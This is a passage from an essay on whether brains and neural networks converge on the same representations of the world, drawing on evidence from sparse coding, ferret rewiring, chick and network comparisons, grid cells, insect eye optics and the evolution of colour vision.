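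That is reasonable in biology, but the strong claim is about all sufficiently capable systems, and a model that could represent everything a bee, a bat and a person can would surely be one. If several teams independently built such models, and the models all organized their representations of the world in the same way, the strong claim would be true of those models, no matter how much bees and bats still differed.

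Two models that both contain the bee's information and the human's may still arrange the world differently. For example, petals A and B might look the same to people but differ by 1 unit in ultraviolet, while petals A and C are the same in ultraviolet but differ by 0.5 units in the colours that people see. A model that gives both kinds of difference equal weight places A nearest to C. A model that gives ultraviolet a quarter of the weight places A only 0.25 units from B, so B becomes A's nearest neighbour.

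Huh and colleagues could answer that enough tasks would settle a model's weights. But the weights would depend on how often each task comes up and how serious each mistake is, and there would be little reason for a model built mainly to serve people to weigh ultraviolet as a bee does.

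## Does the structure of perception come from the world or from the learner?

Two systems that receive the same information can still organize it differently, so the world can't be the only influence on what they learn. To find out how much the world and the learner each contribute, researchers can change one while keeping the other the same. They have done this most thoroughly for the early stages of vision, where cameras can record what reaches the eye and electrodes can record how single cells respond.

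Around 1960, David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel found that many cells in a cat's primary visual cortex, the first area of the cortex to receive signals from the eyes, respond best to a line or edge at one angle in one small part of the view. Any good visual system might have to detect edges, or detecting them might be a peculiarity of brains like a cat's.

### Removing what is predictable

In 1961 the neuroscientist Horace Barlow proposed that the senses use an *efficient code*, which conveys a signal with as few nerve impulses as possible. Impulses use energy, and the human optic nerve has only about a million fibres. An efficient code uses few impulses for anything the receiver could have predicted, so it has to match the statistics of the animal's surroundings.

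Those statistics are fairly simple for natural scenes. Any photograph is a sum of gratings, which are wavy patterns of light and dark. A grating's *spatial frequency* is the number of waves that fit into a given width. In natural scenes, a grating's power, the square of its contrast, falls roughly as one over the square of its frequency, so gratings twice as fine have a quarter of the power. Broad areas of light and dark therefore dominate, and neighbouring points usually have similar brightness.

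Suppose two neighbouring pixels have brightnesses *x* and *y*, measured from the average, each with a variance of 1 and with a correlation of 0.9. An efficient code could replace them with a sum and a difference:

*s* = (*x* + *y*)/√2 and *d* = (*x* − *y*)/√2.

The variance of *s* is (1 + 1 + 1.8)/2 = 1.9, and the variance of *d* is (1 + 1 − 1.8)/2 = 0.1. Their covariance is half the difference between the variances of *x* and *y*, which is zero, so *s* and *d* are uncorrelated. Adding and subtracting again recovers the pixels, so no information is lost. Because *d* varies so little, it takes few impulses to send. If brightness follows a bell curve, sending *s* and *d* instead of *x* and *y* saves about 1.2 bits per pair of pixels at any fine level of precision.

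But removing correlations does not determine which code to use. Once *s* and *d* are rescaled to equal variance, they can be mixed in infinitely many ways that leave the results uncorrelated. Adding and subtracting them again, for example, gives 1.9 times one pixel minus 1.2 times its neighbour, much like a cell in the retina that responds to a spot of light and stops responding when light surrounds the spot. So far, the efficiency argument explains something about the retina, but not edge detectors.

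### How a sparse code produces edge detectors

Any method that uses only correlations between pairs of pixels cannot detect edges. Olshausen and Field (1996), in *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code*, showed this with principal components analysis, which extends the sums and differences above to whole patches of an image. The features it produced spread across the entire patch, and most did not resemble anything in the cortex. It produced the same features from natural scenes as from images with the same power at each frequency but with the gratings randomly shifted, which look like cloudy noise.

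Olshausen and Field suggested that the visual cortex uses a *sparse* code, in which a large set of features is available but each image needs only a few of them. Their program describes a patch of an image, *I*, as a sum of features φᵢ, each multiplied by an activity *a*ᵢ. It tries to minimize the cost

*E* = Σ (*I* − Σᵢ *a*ᵢφᵢ)² + λ Σᵢ *S*(*a*ᵢ/σ),

where the first sum runs over the pixels and σ is a scaling constant. The first term measures how badly the features reproduce the patch. The second penalizes activity that is spread over many features, and λ sets how much that matters. One penalty they used was *S*(*x*) = log(1 + *x*²). With σ = 1, activities of 2 and 0 cost log 5, or 1.61. Two activities of 1.41 have the same total power but cost 2 log 3, or 2.20, so the program prefers to load everything onto one feature.

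The program starts with random features and alternates between two kinds of update:

1. It takes a patch, holds the features fixed, and adjusts the activities until the cost stops falling noticeably.
2. It subtracts its reconstruction from the patch and adds a little of what is left over to each feature, in proportion to that feature's activity. It averages these changes over 100 patches before making them.

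Olshausen and Field also kept adjusting the overall strength of each feature. Otherwise the program could have reduced the penalty by making the features stronger and the activities smaller. They trained 192 features on patches of 16 by 16 pixels from ten photographs of the American Northwest, filtered to even out the power across most frequencies. After about 400,000 presentations, most of the features had become short, oriented edges or bars of various sizes. Their ratio of length to width averaged 1.3, compared with about 2 for simple cells, the type of cortical cell they most resemble.

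Olshausen and Field then gave the same program artificial images with a different structure, so we can compare the effects of changing the world and changing the objective.

| World | Objective | Features learned |
|---|---|---|
| Natural scenes | Remove correlations (principal components) | Patterns across the whole patch |
| Natural scenes | Sparse code | Short, oriented edges and bars |
| Scattered single pixels | Sparse code | Single pixels |
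| A few overlaid gratings | Sparse code | Gratings across the whole patch |

Whether a learner finds edges depends on both the world and the learner. A learner that uses sparse coding finds them only if the world contains them, and one that only removes correlations misses them even when they are present.

Several objectives lead to similar features. Three different penalties produced them, and so did independent component analysis, which looks for statistically independent features. AlexNet, a network trained only to name what was in photographs, also developed edge filters in its first layer. But AlexNet is a *convolutional* network, which applies small filters across the whole image, so its designers had already made its features local. Olshausen and Field acknowledged that their theory does not explain why some cells respond only to movement in one direction, or how cells at later stages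 behave.

### Edges before the eyes open

Newborn animals already have cells that respond to edges, which is evidence against the idea that each animal learns them from what it sees. Evolution could have built them in, or an animal might train itself before its eyes open, when waves of spontaneous activity sweep across the retina. In 2008 Mark Albert and colleagues applied independent component analysis to simulated waves and obtained edge-like features without any pictures of the world.

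In *Transformers self-organize like newborn visual systems when trained in prenatal worlds*, Pandey, Wood and Wood (2026) used transformers, networks that learn which parts of an image to relate to one another instead of starting with local filters. They trained the networks on up to 160,000 frames of simulated waves, with settings based on recordings from chicks, to represent frames less than 300 milliseconds apart similarly and other frames differently. After training, the early layers arranged lines by angle, and the later layers grouped objects by shape instead of colour and drew on wider areas of the image. Neither untrained networks nor networks trained on the frames in shuffled order did any of this.

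The team concludes that genes need not be given a central role in organizing the visual system. That goes too far, because genes build the retina that produces the waves. The result with shuffled frames is also less informative than it looks, because these networks could learn only from the order of the frames. Shuffling therefore left them nothing to learn from, whereas Albert's method had found edges in still frames.

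The waves weaken the case that edge detectors reflect the visible world in particular. A wave has a continuously moving boundary but contains no daylight or solid objects, and many physical processes produce such boundaries, including activity in living tissue. Evolution may have shaped the waves to prepare the brain for real scenes, or almost any wave might have had the same effect.

### Ferrets that see with auditory cortex

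Mriganka Sur's laboratory separated the effect of the input from that of the learner by sending signals from the eye to brain areas that normally process sound. In day-old ferrets, the researchers cut the normal input to the auditory thalamus, the brain's relay station for sound, and destroyed one of the usual targets of fibres from the retina. Those fibres then grew into the auditory thalamus, which passed their signals on to the auditory cortex.

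In *Induction of visual orientation modules in auditory cortex*, Sharma, Angelucci and Sur (2000) showed the grown ferrets gratings at various angles. The auditory cortex of normal ferrets did not respond. In the rewired ferrets, cells in the auditory cortex were as selective for particular angles as cells in a normal visual cortex. In *Visual projections routed to the auditory pathway in ferrets*, Roe, Pallas and colleagues had already found similar proportions of simple cells and other types in the two areas.

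The layout of the cells was less similar. In the visual cortex, cells that prefer the same angle sit together, and groups for different angles meet at points, like the vanes of a pinwheel. Rewired auditory cortex had only 1.1 of these pinwheels per square millimetre, compared with 4.5 in normal visual cortex, and its groups were larger and less evenly spaced. The tuning of individual cells apparently came from the input, but the tissue still influenced their layout.

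Laurie von Melchner, Sarah Pallas and Sur tested whether ferrets could use these signals, this time rewiring only one side of the brain. As Mind Hacks' *Lightning is always seen, thunder always heard* (2006) explains, the ferrets learned to go one way when the normal side received a light and the other way when they heard a sound. When a light then appeared that only the rewired side could register, they went the way they had learned for lights. They could also use the rewired pathway to tell coarse gratings from fine ones, although their vision through it was less sharp than normal.

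Makin and Krakauer (2023), in *Against cortical reorganisation*, accept that the auditory cortex was responsible for the ferrets' response to light, because destroying it abolished the response. But they deny that it had taken on a new function. Detecting a light does not require cells tuned to angles, so the ferrets' behaviour doesn't show that anything in the brain used the new map. They think the auditory cortex applied a general ability to unfamiliar input. Sur's team had likewise proposed that the primary sensory areas all perform similar operations, whichever sense supplies the signals. The test with coarse and fine gratings requires more than detection, but it doesn't involve angles either.

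If the sensory areas share one general procedure, differences between seeing and hearing must come largely from the input. This only partly supports the view that the structure of perception comes from the world, because the surgery changed neither the ferret's world nor its eyes. The experiment can't show how the same cortex would have responded to input from a different kind of eye.

### Chicks and networks raised in the same room

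Animals and machines usually differ in both design and experience, so comparing them confuses the effects of the two. Justin Wood's laboratory at Indiana University removes most of the difference in experience. *Parallel development of object recognition in newborn chicks and deep neural networks* (Pandey, Lee and colleagues, 2024) starts from an earlier experiment in which 35 chicks hatched in darkness and spent a week with one virtual object. The object turned back and forth through 60 degrees on a screen. Chicks become attached to an object they see this way, and in the second week they preferred it to an unfamiliar one across 12 viewpoint ranges, 11 of which were new to them.

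The team built a virtual copy of the chamber, recorded what an animal moving through it could see, and trained networks on the unlabeled images. A simple classifier then used each network's representations to tell the two objects apart from new viewpoints, a task on which guessing would score 50%.

| Convolutional network | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| 4 layers | 52.5% | 77.2% |
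| 10 layers | 60.1% | 88.9% |
| 34 layers | 76.1% | 80.3% |

The smallest network learned from the order of the frames, and the other two learned by comparing altered copies of the same picture. The largest network did well even before training, because the assumption that nearby pixels belong together is built into each convolutional layer. The smaller networks caught up through training. We therefore can't tell from a network's score after training how much came from its design and how much from its experience. Transformers, which lack this assumption, also learned the task, though not quite as well.

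Networks that learned from the order of the frames tended to do worse on the viewpoints that were hard for the chicks. With one exception, their results matched the average chick's at least as closely as individual chicks' results did. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the classifier received correct answers for some viewpoints, which the chicks never did. In a version without answers, most of the networks still treated the familiar object as more familiar than the new one, including from new angles.

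The networks needed surprisingly little from the world. Those trained in the bare chamber did about as well overall as those trained on video from cameras people wore in their daily lives. Seeing a single solid object from many positions seems to be enough for this task.

However, edges alone are not enough for object recognition to develop. In *The Development of Object Recognition Requires Experience with the Surface Features*, chicks recognized objects with surfaces but not line drawings of the same objects. Pandey, Wood and Wood ran the same experiments on neural networks in *Common visual learning constraints in transformers and newborn brains*, and reported that transformers had the same pattern of successes and failures as the chicks.

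### What experience cannot teach or undo

The best evidence for the learner's side comes from animals whose experience contradicts what they expect. Wood, Ullman and colleagues (2024), in *Object permanence in newborn chicks is robust against opposing evidence*, raised four chicks in a virtual world where an object that went behind one of two screens always came out from behind the other. The chicks saw this thousands of times, so a chick that learned from the statistics should have waited at the other screen. All four instead spent more time at the screen where the object had disappeared, as did four chicks raised in a normal virtual world.

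Eight chicks is a small sample, and a chick that went to where the object was last visible would behave the same way without believing that objects persist. An experiment with eight other chicks partly addresses the second problem. A screen slid in front of the object and carried it out of sight to one side, and seven of the eight chicks went to the correct screen. But none of them had lived in the world with the teleporting object. Experience also has some effect, because chicks that see objects jump about in full view are later worse at finding hidden ones.

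The expectation that objects persist is true, so Shepard could take this result as evidence that evolution had built in a lasting fact about the world. The result is a problem for the view that each animal learns the world's structure from what it sees. Wood and colleagues suggest that animals could learn the expectation from retinal waves, since these also move along continuous paths.

Some visual circuits can form without being trained by neural activity. Zebrafish larvae swim along with a moving pattern, a reflex that helps them hold their position in a current. Barabási, Schuhknecht and Engert (2024), in *Functional neuronal circuits emerge in the absence of developmental activity*, raised larvae in a drug that blocks nerve impulses, so neither scenery nor spontaneous waves could train their brains. Once the drug had washed out, the fish followed the pattern with 75–90% accuracy. This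 reflex is much simpler than recognizing an object, but the result shows that growth alone can wire a working visual circuit.

### The grid-cell dispute

In navigation, as in vision, researchers have asked whether a task forces a learner to develop one representation. A rat's brain has *place cells*, which typically fire in one part of a room, and *grid cells*, which fire at many points that form a regular triangular pattern across the floor. Grid cells come in groups, called modules, each with its own spacing. The room itself has no triangular pattern, so it would be remarkable if networks that learned to navigate developed one too.

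In 2018 two teams reported grid-like firing patterns in networks trained to *path-integrate*, which means keeping track of position by adding up one's own movements. Cueva and Wei (2018), in *Emergence of grid-like representations by training recurrent neural networks*, found regular patterns, and Andrea Banino and colleagues at DeepMind found hexagonal ones (also called triangular), in which each point has six nearest neighbours. *If Grid Cells are the Answer, What is the Question?* (2026), a review of the field, notes that Cueva and Wei's patterns were often square.

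In 2022 Rylan Schaeffer, Mikail Khona and Ila Fiete trained many such networks with different settings. Most learned to track their position, but few developed grid cells. Whether they did depended on the output they were trained to produce. Networks that had to output coordinates, or the activity of simulated place cells with a simple peak, generally had no hexagonal grids. Grids appeared when each simulated place cell was active near its centre and suppressed in a ring around it, and the width the designer chose for this pattern set the spacing of the grid. They concluded that a network trained on a task will not resemble the brain unless someone builds in the right biases, and compared this to the no-free-lunch theorem.

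Ben Sorscher, Surya Ganguli and other modellers replied that their theory had already predicted which networks would develop grids. Peaks surrounded by suppressed rings make one spatial frequency stand out, so the network represents space with gratings of that frequency. If activity can't be negative, the best combination is three gratings at 60 degrees to one another, which make a hexagonal pattern. This defends their theory well, but it also implies that the need to track position does not produce grid cells by itself.

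Later work tries to derive the grids from requirements that a brain would plausibly face. *Actionable Neural Representations* (2022) requires a code in which the same step changes the representation in the same way everywhere, so that a step north followed by a step south always cancels out. It also requires that firing rates not be negative, that total activity be limited, and that different places be easy to tell apart. The code that best meets these requirements consists of several modules of hexagonal grid cells. In 2023 Schaeffer, Khona, Fiete and others also obtained several modules, using a network that wasn't trained to imitate place cells.

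According to the 2026 review, the work as a whole strongly supports the idea that grid cells are an efficient code for tracking position. Efficient coding alone produces hexagonal grids that point in different directions, and path integration aligns them. The review also acknowledges that none of the trained networks has been shown to track position by the mechanism in older, hand-built models of the brain. Mikkel Lepperød and colleagues reported in 2023 that the grid cells in their virtual agents weren't responsible for path integration.

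Whether grid cells emerge in a neural network still depends on the network's design. In *A simple model of co-emergence of grid and place fields* (2026), one change to the network cut the number of grid cells in one group of neurons from 58 to 3, and another eliminated them, while place cells survived nearly every change. Li, Deng and Wang found grid-like activity even in networks with non-spatial tasks in *Grid Cells Are Ubiquitous in Neural Networks* (2020), but in their navigation networks this activity required "a proper setting of training parameters".

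The networks without grid cells still tracked their position, so they had captured the geometry of the floor in some other form. That is enough to support the middle claim, but it counts against the strong claim. A defender of the strong claim could answer that these networks had only one task, and that needing to be efficient and to cope with new rooms would lead them to the same code. The 2022 derivation supports this answer for brains, whose cells cannot fire at negative rates, but an artificial network can use negative numbers unless its designer prevents it.

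## Why do species in the same physical world sense it so differently?

A brain can organize only the information its sense organs deliver, and physics limits what they can deliver. For example, an eye that sees finer detail usually has to gather less light, take up more space or use more energy. Species make these trade-offs differently, partly because their needs differ and partly because of their ancestry.

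### Blur and noise

Light spreads out as it passes through an opening, an effect that physicists call *diffraction*. Because of it, even a perfect lens turns the image of a star into a small disc. The angular width of the disc is roughly

θ ≈ λ/*D*,

where λ is the wavelength of the light, *D* is the width of the opening, and the angle is in radians (one radian is about 57 degrees). Land (2000), in *The Evolution of Eyes*, applies this to light with a wavelength of 0.5 micrometres, or half a thousandth of a millimetre. A bee's eye is made up of many small units, each with its own lens about 25 micrometres wide. The blur is therefore 0.02 radians, or 1.15 degrees, about the width of a thumbnail at arm's length. A human pupil in daylight is a hundred times wider than the bee's lens, so its blur is a hundred times smaller, less than one arc minute (a sixtieth of a degree). Plus Magazine's *What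 can we see* multiplies λ/*D* by 1.22 to get the smallest angle at which two points of light remain distinct, but the dependence on wavelength and width is the same.

The other limit is that light arrives as separate photons, at random moments. If a receptor catches *N* photons on average, the actual count typically varies by about √*N*, so the relative error is 1/√*N*. With 100 photons the error is 10%, and with 10,000 it is 1%. Suppose one grey patch is 5% brighter than another, and a receptor catches about *N* photons from each. The difference is 0.05*N* photons, and the typical error in that difference is √(2*N*), which is just as large when *N* is 800. An animal that has to act before its receptors have caught that many photons will often misjudge which patch is brighter, however good its brain is.

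In bright light, the receptors themselves limit how well an eye can see. *Investments in photoreceptors compete with investments in optics to determine eye design* (Heras and Laughlin, 2026) explains that a fly's receptor contains thousands of tiny projections called microvilli. Each responds to one photon at a time and misses any that arrive before it has finished. In daylight, the receptor's signal-to-noise ratio therefore can't exceed half the square root of the number of microvilli. A receptor 100 micrometres long has about 23,000 of them, which allows a ratio of about 76. Doubling its length would raise the ratio by only 41%, and the extra tissue would use space and energy that could have gone into larger lenses. Heras and Laughlin find that receptors take up 40–80% of eye volume in insects that are active by day. The best eye design therefore depends on how much space and energy an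 animal can devote to its eyes, as well as on the light.

### The size of a bee's lenses

Each lens in a bee's compound eye contributes one point to the picture. On an eye of radius *R*, neighbouring lenses of width *D* point in directions that differ by *D*/*R* radians. Narrower lenses sample the view more finely, but each one blurs it more. A rough measure of the smallest detail that the eye can register combines the two angles:

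√[(λ/*D*)² + (*D*/*R*)²].

This is smallest when the two angles are equal, which gives *D* = √(λ*R*). For a radius of 1.2 millimetres, about that of a bee's eye, the best lens width is √(0.5 × 1,200), or 24.5 micrometres. Real bee lenses are very close to that width.

| Lens width | Blur from diffraction | Angle between lenses | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12.5 micrometres | 2.3° | 0.6° | 2.4° |
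| 25 micrometres | 1.1° | 1.2° | 1.7° |
| 50 micrometres | 0.6° | 2.4° | 2.5° |

Insects that fly in dim light need a different compromise. *Body size limits dim-light foraging activity in stingless bees* describes eyes by the product of lens width and the angle between lenses. A value of about 0.3 micrometres means an eye is as sharp as diffraction allows, and higher values mean it is less sharp but collects more light. Many night-active insects have *superposition* eyes. According to *Night skies through animals' eyes*, the dark pigment between the units in these eyes can withdraw, so that many lenses focus light from the same point onto one receptor. Land reports that this can make the image up to 100 times brighter, which would cut the relative error from photon noise to a tenth.

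The same formulas show why no insect sees as sharply as a person. To resolve one arc minute, or 0.00029 radians, an insect's eye would need lenses λ/θ wide, which is 1.7 millimetres. For neighbouring lenses to point one arc minute apart, the radius of the eye would have to be *D*/θ, or λ/θ², which is 5.9 metres. The eye would be about 12 metres across, a figure Land credits to Mallock's 1894 calculation. In 1976 Kirschfeld reduced the width to about one metre by requiring sharp vision only at the centre of the view, as in human eyes. Even this eye would need a million lenses, according to *The Evolution of Complex Organs*.

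To see twice as sharply, a compound eye needs lenses twice as wide and twice as many of them in each row, so the eye has to be four times as wide. An eye with a single lens only has to be twice as wide. Dragonflies have some of the sharpest insect eyes, with as little as 0.24 degrees between units, and *The Resolution of Insect Compound Eyes* (2013) concludes that diffraction rules out anything finer in a compound eye of realistic size.

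Land finds it puzzling that insects have kept this design, since many insect larvae have good single-lens eyes. A single lens turns the image upside down, so insects with brains wired for an upright image might have seen worse while evolving single-lens eyes. But the ancestors of spiders apparently made this change, so Land is not fully convinced by the explanation. If it is right, bees see coarsely partly because of how their ancestors' brains were wired, and not because coarse vision suits them best.

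### Cameras and telescopes

A phone camera with an opening 2.5 millimetres wide has the same diffraction blur as a human eye. Putting more pixels behind the lens only records the blur in more detail. The Hubble Space Telescope's mirror is 2.4 metres wide, so its blur is nearly a thousand times smaller. Engineers can also use shorter wavelengths, or combine the light from several telescopes so that the distance between them takes the place of *D*. They can reduce photon noise with a longer exposure, but anything that moves during the exposure will smear.

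Some microscopes appear to overcome diffraction by making molecules glow a few at a time. If each blurred disc of light can be assumed to come from a single molecule, a computer can locate the disc's centre much more precisely than the disc's width. Photon noise limits this precision. With *N* photons, the error is roughly the width divided by √*N*, so 100 photons locate the molecule to within about a tenth of the width. A machine can therefore resolve far finer detail than any animal, but its design still involves trade-offs between size, time and light.

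### Why would colour have three dimensions?

A single type of light receptor can't distinguish colour from brightness. Suppose it catches 50% of the photons at one wavelength and 10% at another. It will catch 50 photons from a light that delivers 100 at the first wavelength, and also 50 from a light that delivers 500 at the second. To tell the lights apart, an animal has to compare receptors of different types, and each new type adds at most one dimension to the colours it can see. Most people have three types of *cone*, the receptors for daylight vision, so they can match the colour of any surface by adjusting a mixture of three lights.

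Shepard conjectured that colour vision has three dimensions because an animal needs three to correct for changes in daylight and see a leaf or a berry as the same colour all day. Daylight varies in about three ways. Its overall brightness changes. The share of long, reddish wavelengths changes with the height of the sun and with the dust and water vapour in the air. The share of short, bluish wavelengths changes because air scatters them, so they dominate in the shade. Surfaces are unlikely to explain the three dimensions, because it takes between five and eight numbers to describe how a natural surface reflects each wavelength.

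A simplified example with only two kinds of light shows why a correction requires more than one receptor type. A red surface reflects 60% of long-wavelength light and 20% of short-wavelength light, and a blue surface does the reverse. The table gives the total light each surface sends to the eye.

| | Setting sun (100 long, 40 short) | Open shade (40 long, 100 short) |
|---|---|---|
| Red surface | 68 | 44 |
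| Blue surface | 44 | 68 |

An animal that only added up the light would see the red surface as the lighter one at sunset and the darker one in the shade. An animal with a receptor for each kind of light would get 60 and 8 from the red surface at sunset, and 24 and 20 in the shade. If it could use the rest of the scene to estimate the incoming light, it could divide by that estimate and get 60% and 20% both times.

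Shepard thought the argument might apply to other planets. Life with good eyesight probably needs a steady star and an atmosphere that lets through a limited band of wavelengths. The light would then vary mainly in its total amount and at the two ends of the band, which again makes three dimensions.

However, three receptor types can't fully correct for changes in lighting, because surfaces vary in more than three ways. Two fabrics can match under a shop's lamps and look different outdoors, and no correction applied to three cone signals can prevent this. By the method Shepard relied on, recovering everything about a surface's colour would take six to nine receptor types. He accepted that three types miss a lot, and argued only that they keep the colours we do see stable. But if more types would be better, he needed to explain why evolution stopped at three.

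Photon noise may limit the number of receptor types in an eye. In an eye like ours, each cone samples a different point in the image, so adding a new type leaves room for fewer cones of the existing types. The eye then has fewer samples of each kind and less light for each comparison. This trade-off doesn't explain why an eye would have three types in particular. It is also different in most compound eyes, where the eight or nine receptors behind a lens share the same view and can respond to different wavelengths.

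### From two receptor types to twelve

Colour receptors vary much more among animals active by day than they would if daylight fixed the number of dimensions in colour vision, since most of these animals would then have three.

| Animal | Receptor types used for colour | Fit with the conjecture |
|---|---|---|
| Most mammals | 2 | Too few |
| Honeybees | 3 | Good |
| Most people | 3 | Good |
| Most birds | 4 | Too many |
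| Some mantis shrimps | 12 | Far too many, unless they yield few dimensions |

The bee is Shepard's best case. In the 1910s Karl von Frisch trained bees to find sugar water on a blue card, then hid the card among cards in many shades of grey. Bees that saw only brightness would have confused the blue with one of the greys, but these bees went to the blue. Later recordings found that bees have three receptor types, which respond best to wavelengths of about 344 (ultraviolet), 436 (blue) and 544 (green) nanometres. The peaks for human cones are about 420, 530 and 560 nanometres. Colour vision therefore has three dimensions in both bees and people, although they don't see the same colours.

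Human cones also seem an odd way to measure daylight, because two of the three types respond to nearly the same wavelengths. They are similar because a pigment gene was duplicated in our primate ancestors and the copies have diverged only a little. Many biologists think the extra type spread because it helped primates find ripe fruit or young leaves among mature ones, which need not depend on correcting for daylight.

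Shepard listed birds alongside bees and humans as having three-dimensional colour vision, but most birds have a fourth cone type, which responds to violet or ultraviolet light and which they use to see colour. In 2020 Mary Caswell Stoddard and colleagues trained wild hummingbirds to associate one of two coloured lights with sugar water. The birds could tell a mixture of ultraviolet and green from pure green, for example.

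Shepard allowed that extra dimensions might evolve when animals choose mates by their colours. That exception doesn't explain the fourth cone type in birds, because early vertebrates already had four, long before feathers evolved. Mammals later lost two of them, probably because their ancestors were nocturnal for a very long time. This fits another of his exceptions, that an animal living in the dark may gain more from sensitivity to light than from colour constancy. But many mammals that are now active by day, such as horses and most squirrels, still have two types. Shepard suggested that a third might improve their colour constancy only slightly. If so, daylight only weakly favours three dimensions, which also makes it a less convincing explanation for human colour vision.

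Mantis shrimps have twelve types of colour receptor, more than any theory of colour vision seems to call for. In 2014 Hanne Thoen and colleagues trained them to approach a light of one wavelength for food, then offered them a choice between that wavelength and another. The animals began to fail when the difference between the two wavelengths shrank to between 12 and 25 nanometres. People can detect differences of a few nanometres across much of the spectrum. If mantis shrimps compared signals from neighbouring receptor types, as other animals do, they should have done about as well.

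Thoen and colleagues proposed that mantis shrimps don't compare signals between their twelve receptor types. As the eye scans an object, the pattern of responses across the twelve types may identify the colour directly, which would be quick but coarse. Twelve receptor types therefore need not mean twelve dimensions of colour, as a defender of Shepard could point out, but nobody has shown that a mantis shrimp's colours have three dimensions either.

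Computer models can test other explanations for the number of pigments. *Paleoinspired Vision* (2024) simulates how different sets of pigments would record colour images and measures how accurately a machine-vision program recognizes what the images show. The team uses this accuracy as a stand-in for natural selection to study topics such as the third primate pigment and the persistence of colour blindness. Such a model can show when an extra pigment helps recognition, but not whether early primates gained more from recognizing objects or from seeing steady colours.

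The daylight conjecture explains well why an animal would benefit from more than one type of receptor. But the evidence that daylight fixes the number at three is poor, because animals under the same sun have kept two, three or four cone types for tens of millions of years.

### Giving an animal a new receptor

A mouse might lack a third dimension of colour because its eyes don't supply the information or because its brain couldn't use it. In 2007 Gerald Jacobs, Jeremy Nathans and colleagues tested these explanations by replacing a pigment gene on the mouse X chromosome with the gene for the human long-wavelength pigment. Females have two X chromosomes, and each of their cells switches one off at random. A female with one human and one mouse version of the gene therefore had a patchwork of cones, some with each pigment, in addition to the ultraviolet-sensitive pigment that all mice have.

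Researchers showed mice three lit panels and rewarded them for touching the one that differed in wavelength. Ordinary mice could not tell apart certain lights of matched brightness, but some females with an extra cone pigment learned to after thousands of trials. Their brains had not evolved to handle this pigment, since no ancestor had used it, but the mice had it from an early age and their brains may have adjusted to it as they developed. They might also have passed the test without seeing a new colour, because their two kinds of cone were scattered in patches and a uniform panel could have looked more mottled at some wavelengths than at others.

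In 2009 Katherine Mancuso, Jay Neitz and colleagues tested the role of development by treating adult squirrel monkeys. Males of the species have only two types of cone and confuse some colours much as red-green colour-blind people do. The team injected two males with a virus that carried the gene for the human long-wavelength pigment into some of their existing cones. Before treatment, the monkeys could not find patches of certain blue-green and reddish-violet hues among grey dots of varying brightness. About 20 weeks after treatment, once the new pigment had built up, they could find the patches without a long period of learning. They could still do so more than two years after treatment.

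The monkey experiment shows that an adult brain can use signals from a new kind of cone, even if it never received them in infancy. But many female squirrel monkeys naturally have three types of cone, so males may inherit a brain already prepared for a third. The mice could not have inherited such preparation. Together, the experiments are good evidence that the animals lacked a dimension of color vision because of their eyes, not their brains.

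The two experiments don't show that a brain could use any receptor. In both, the new pigment went into ordinary cones, which were already connected to circuits that compare neighbouring cones. Mancuso and colleagues suggested that the monkeys may have needed no new wiring, because the treatment could have split one existing comparison, between short wavelengths and the rest, into two. Neither team found out which of the new colours looked similar to the animals. A mouse that can tell two lights apart as a person does may still differ from a person in which colours it judges to be similar.

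### Eyes that evolved in a computer

Real species differ in ancestry, body, habitat and needs all at once, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of any one of these. In *What if eye...?*, Tiwary, Young and colleagues (2025) let eyes evolve in simulated animals that all began with one eye containing a single receptor. A program varied the number of eyes, their positions and the number of receptors in each. It gave every new design an untrained neural network, so animals inherited nothing their predecessors had learned, and trained the network by rewarding success at a task. The designs of the animals that performed best then shaped the next generation.

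One population had to run through a maze without hitting the walls. After 50 generations, most of its animals had about seven small eyes spread around the body, each with four receptors. The other population had to find a food ball among poisonous ones that differed only in the rotation of a fine pattern. Its animals evolved two forward-facing eyes with 225 receptors each. Each population evolved five times from different random starting numbers, and the contrast between wide, coarse vision and narrow, sharp vision appeared consistently.

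Since the physics was the same for both populations, this is good evidence that one physical world can favour quite different eyes. It is weaker evidence about the effect of the task alone, because the surroundings also changed, from a maze with striped barriers to an open field with patterned balls. The form of the eyes also depends on details of the simulation. In an earlier version of the study, posted by Tiwary and colleagues in January 2025, the maze runners evolved what the team called compound eyes, with a total field of view of 270 degrees. In the published version the field of view is 135 degrees, and the eyes resemble the unusual eyes of a small group of parasitic insects. The team thinks ordinary compound eyes were not favoured because the simulation left out some of their advantages, such as the way their units pack together.

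A further experiment shows evolution repeatedly reaching the same solution. The team first let only the pupils of the food-seeking animals change. The pupils shrank almost to pinholes, which made the image sharper but so dark that photon noise limited performance. After 30 generations, the team also let the eyes evolve material that bends light. Performance dipped at first because the early shapes were random. Focusing lenses then evolved, and the pupils widened again, since a lens can keep the image sharp even when the pupil is wide. The program rewarded only finding food, not image quality, but the team had supplied a material that could become a lens.

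Tiwary and colleagues also varied the size of the neural network and the sharpness of the eyes independently. Larger networks performed better only if the eyes also became sharper, because processing could not recover detail that the eye had not recorded. A longer memory partly made up for a smaller network, especially when the targets moved. The biologist Lauren Sumner-Rooney, who was not involved, says in MIT Media Lab's *Why have so many different eyes evolved?* that linking vision to learning in this way comes much closer to real biology than older models did. But each simulated animal had only one of the two tasks, and an animal that has to do both might need a different eye from either.

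### Inventions that recur and senses that are rare

If physics allows only a few good solutions, unrelated animals should arrive at them independently. In *The Evolution of Eyes*, Land and Fernald (1992) cite an anatomical survey by Luitfried von Salvini-Plawen and Ernst Mayr, who concluded that simple eyespots had evolved at least 40 times and perhaps as many as 65. Eyes with good optics are much less common, occurring in only six of the 33 major animal groups, though those six contain about 96% of known species.

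The most impressive case is the ball-shaped lens of fish and octopuses. A ball of uniform material blurs the image because it bends the outer rays too strongly. These lenses are densest at the centre and become gradually less dense towards the edge, which brings all the rays to a focus. The density gradient also shortens the focal length from about 4 times the lens's radius to about 2.5 times. Land and Fernald count at least eight separate origins of this kind of lens, in animals that include snails, a marine worm and a small crustacean. Among the large underwater eyes whose optics had been examined, they found none with a uniform lens.

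One objection is that these lineages may not be fully independent. In 1995 Walter Gehring's laboratory put *Pax-6*, a mouse gene that helps to start eye growth, into fruit flies. The flies grew extra fly eyes in unusual places such as their legs. Gehring argued that all eyes descend from a single prototype. Land replied that some eyeless animals also have the gene and that it helps to form other organs, so different lineages may have separately come to use it for eyes. However, the light-catching proteins of all animal eyes share a common ancestor, so eyes in every lineage evolved partly from inherited components.

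Shared ancestry is a poor explanation for the lens itself, because squid lenses are almost entirely a single enzyme and fish lenses are made of other proteins. If different materials repeatedly end up with the same density gradient, there is probably only one good way, physically, to make such a lens.

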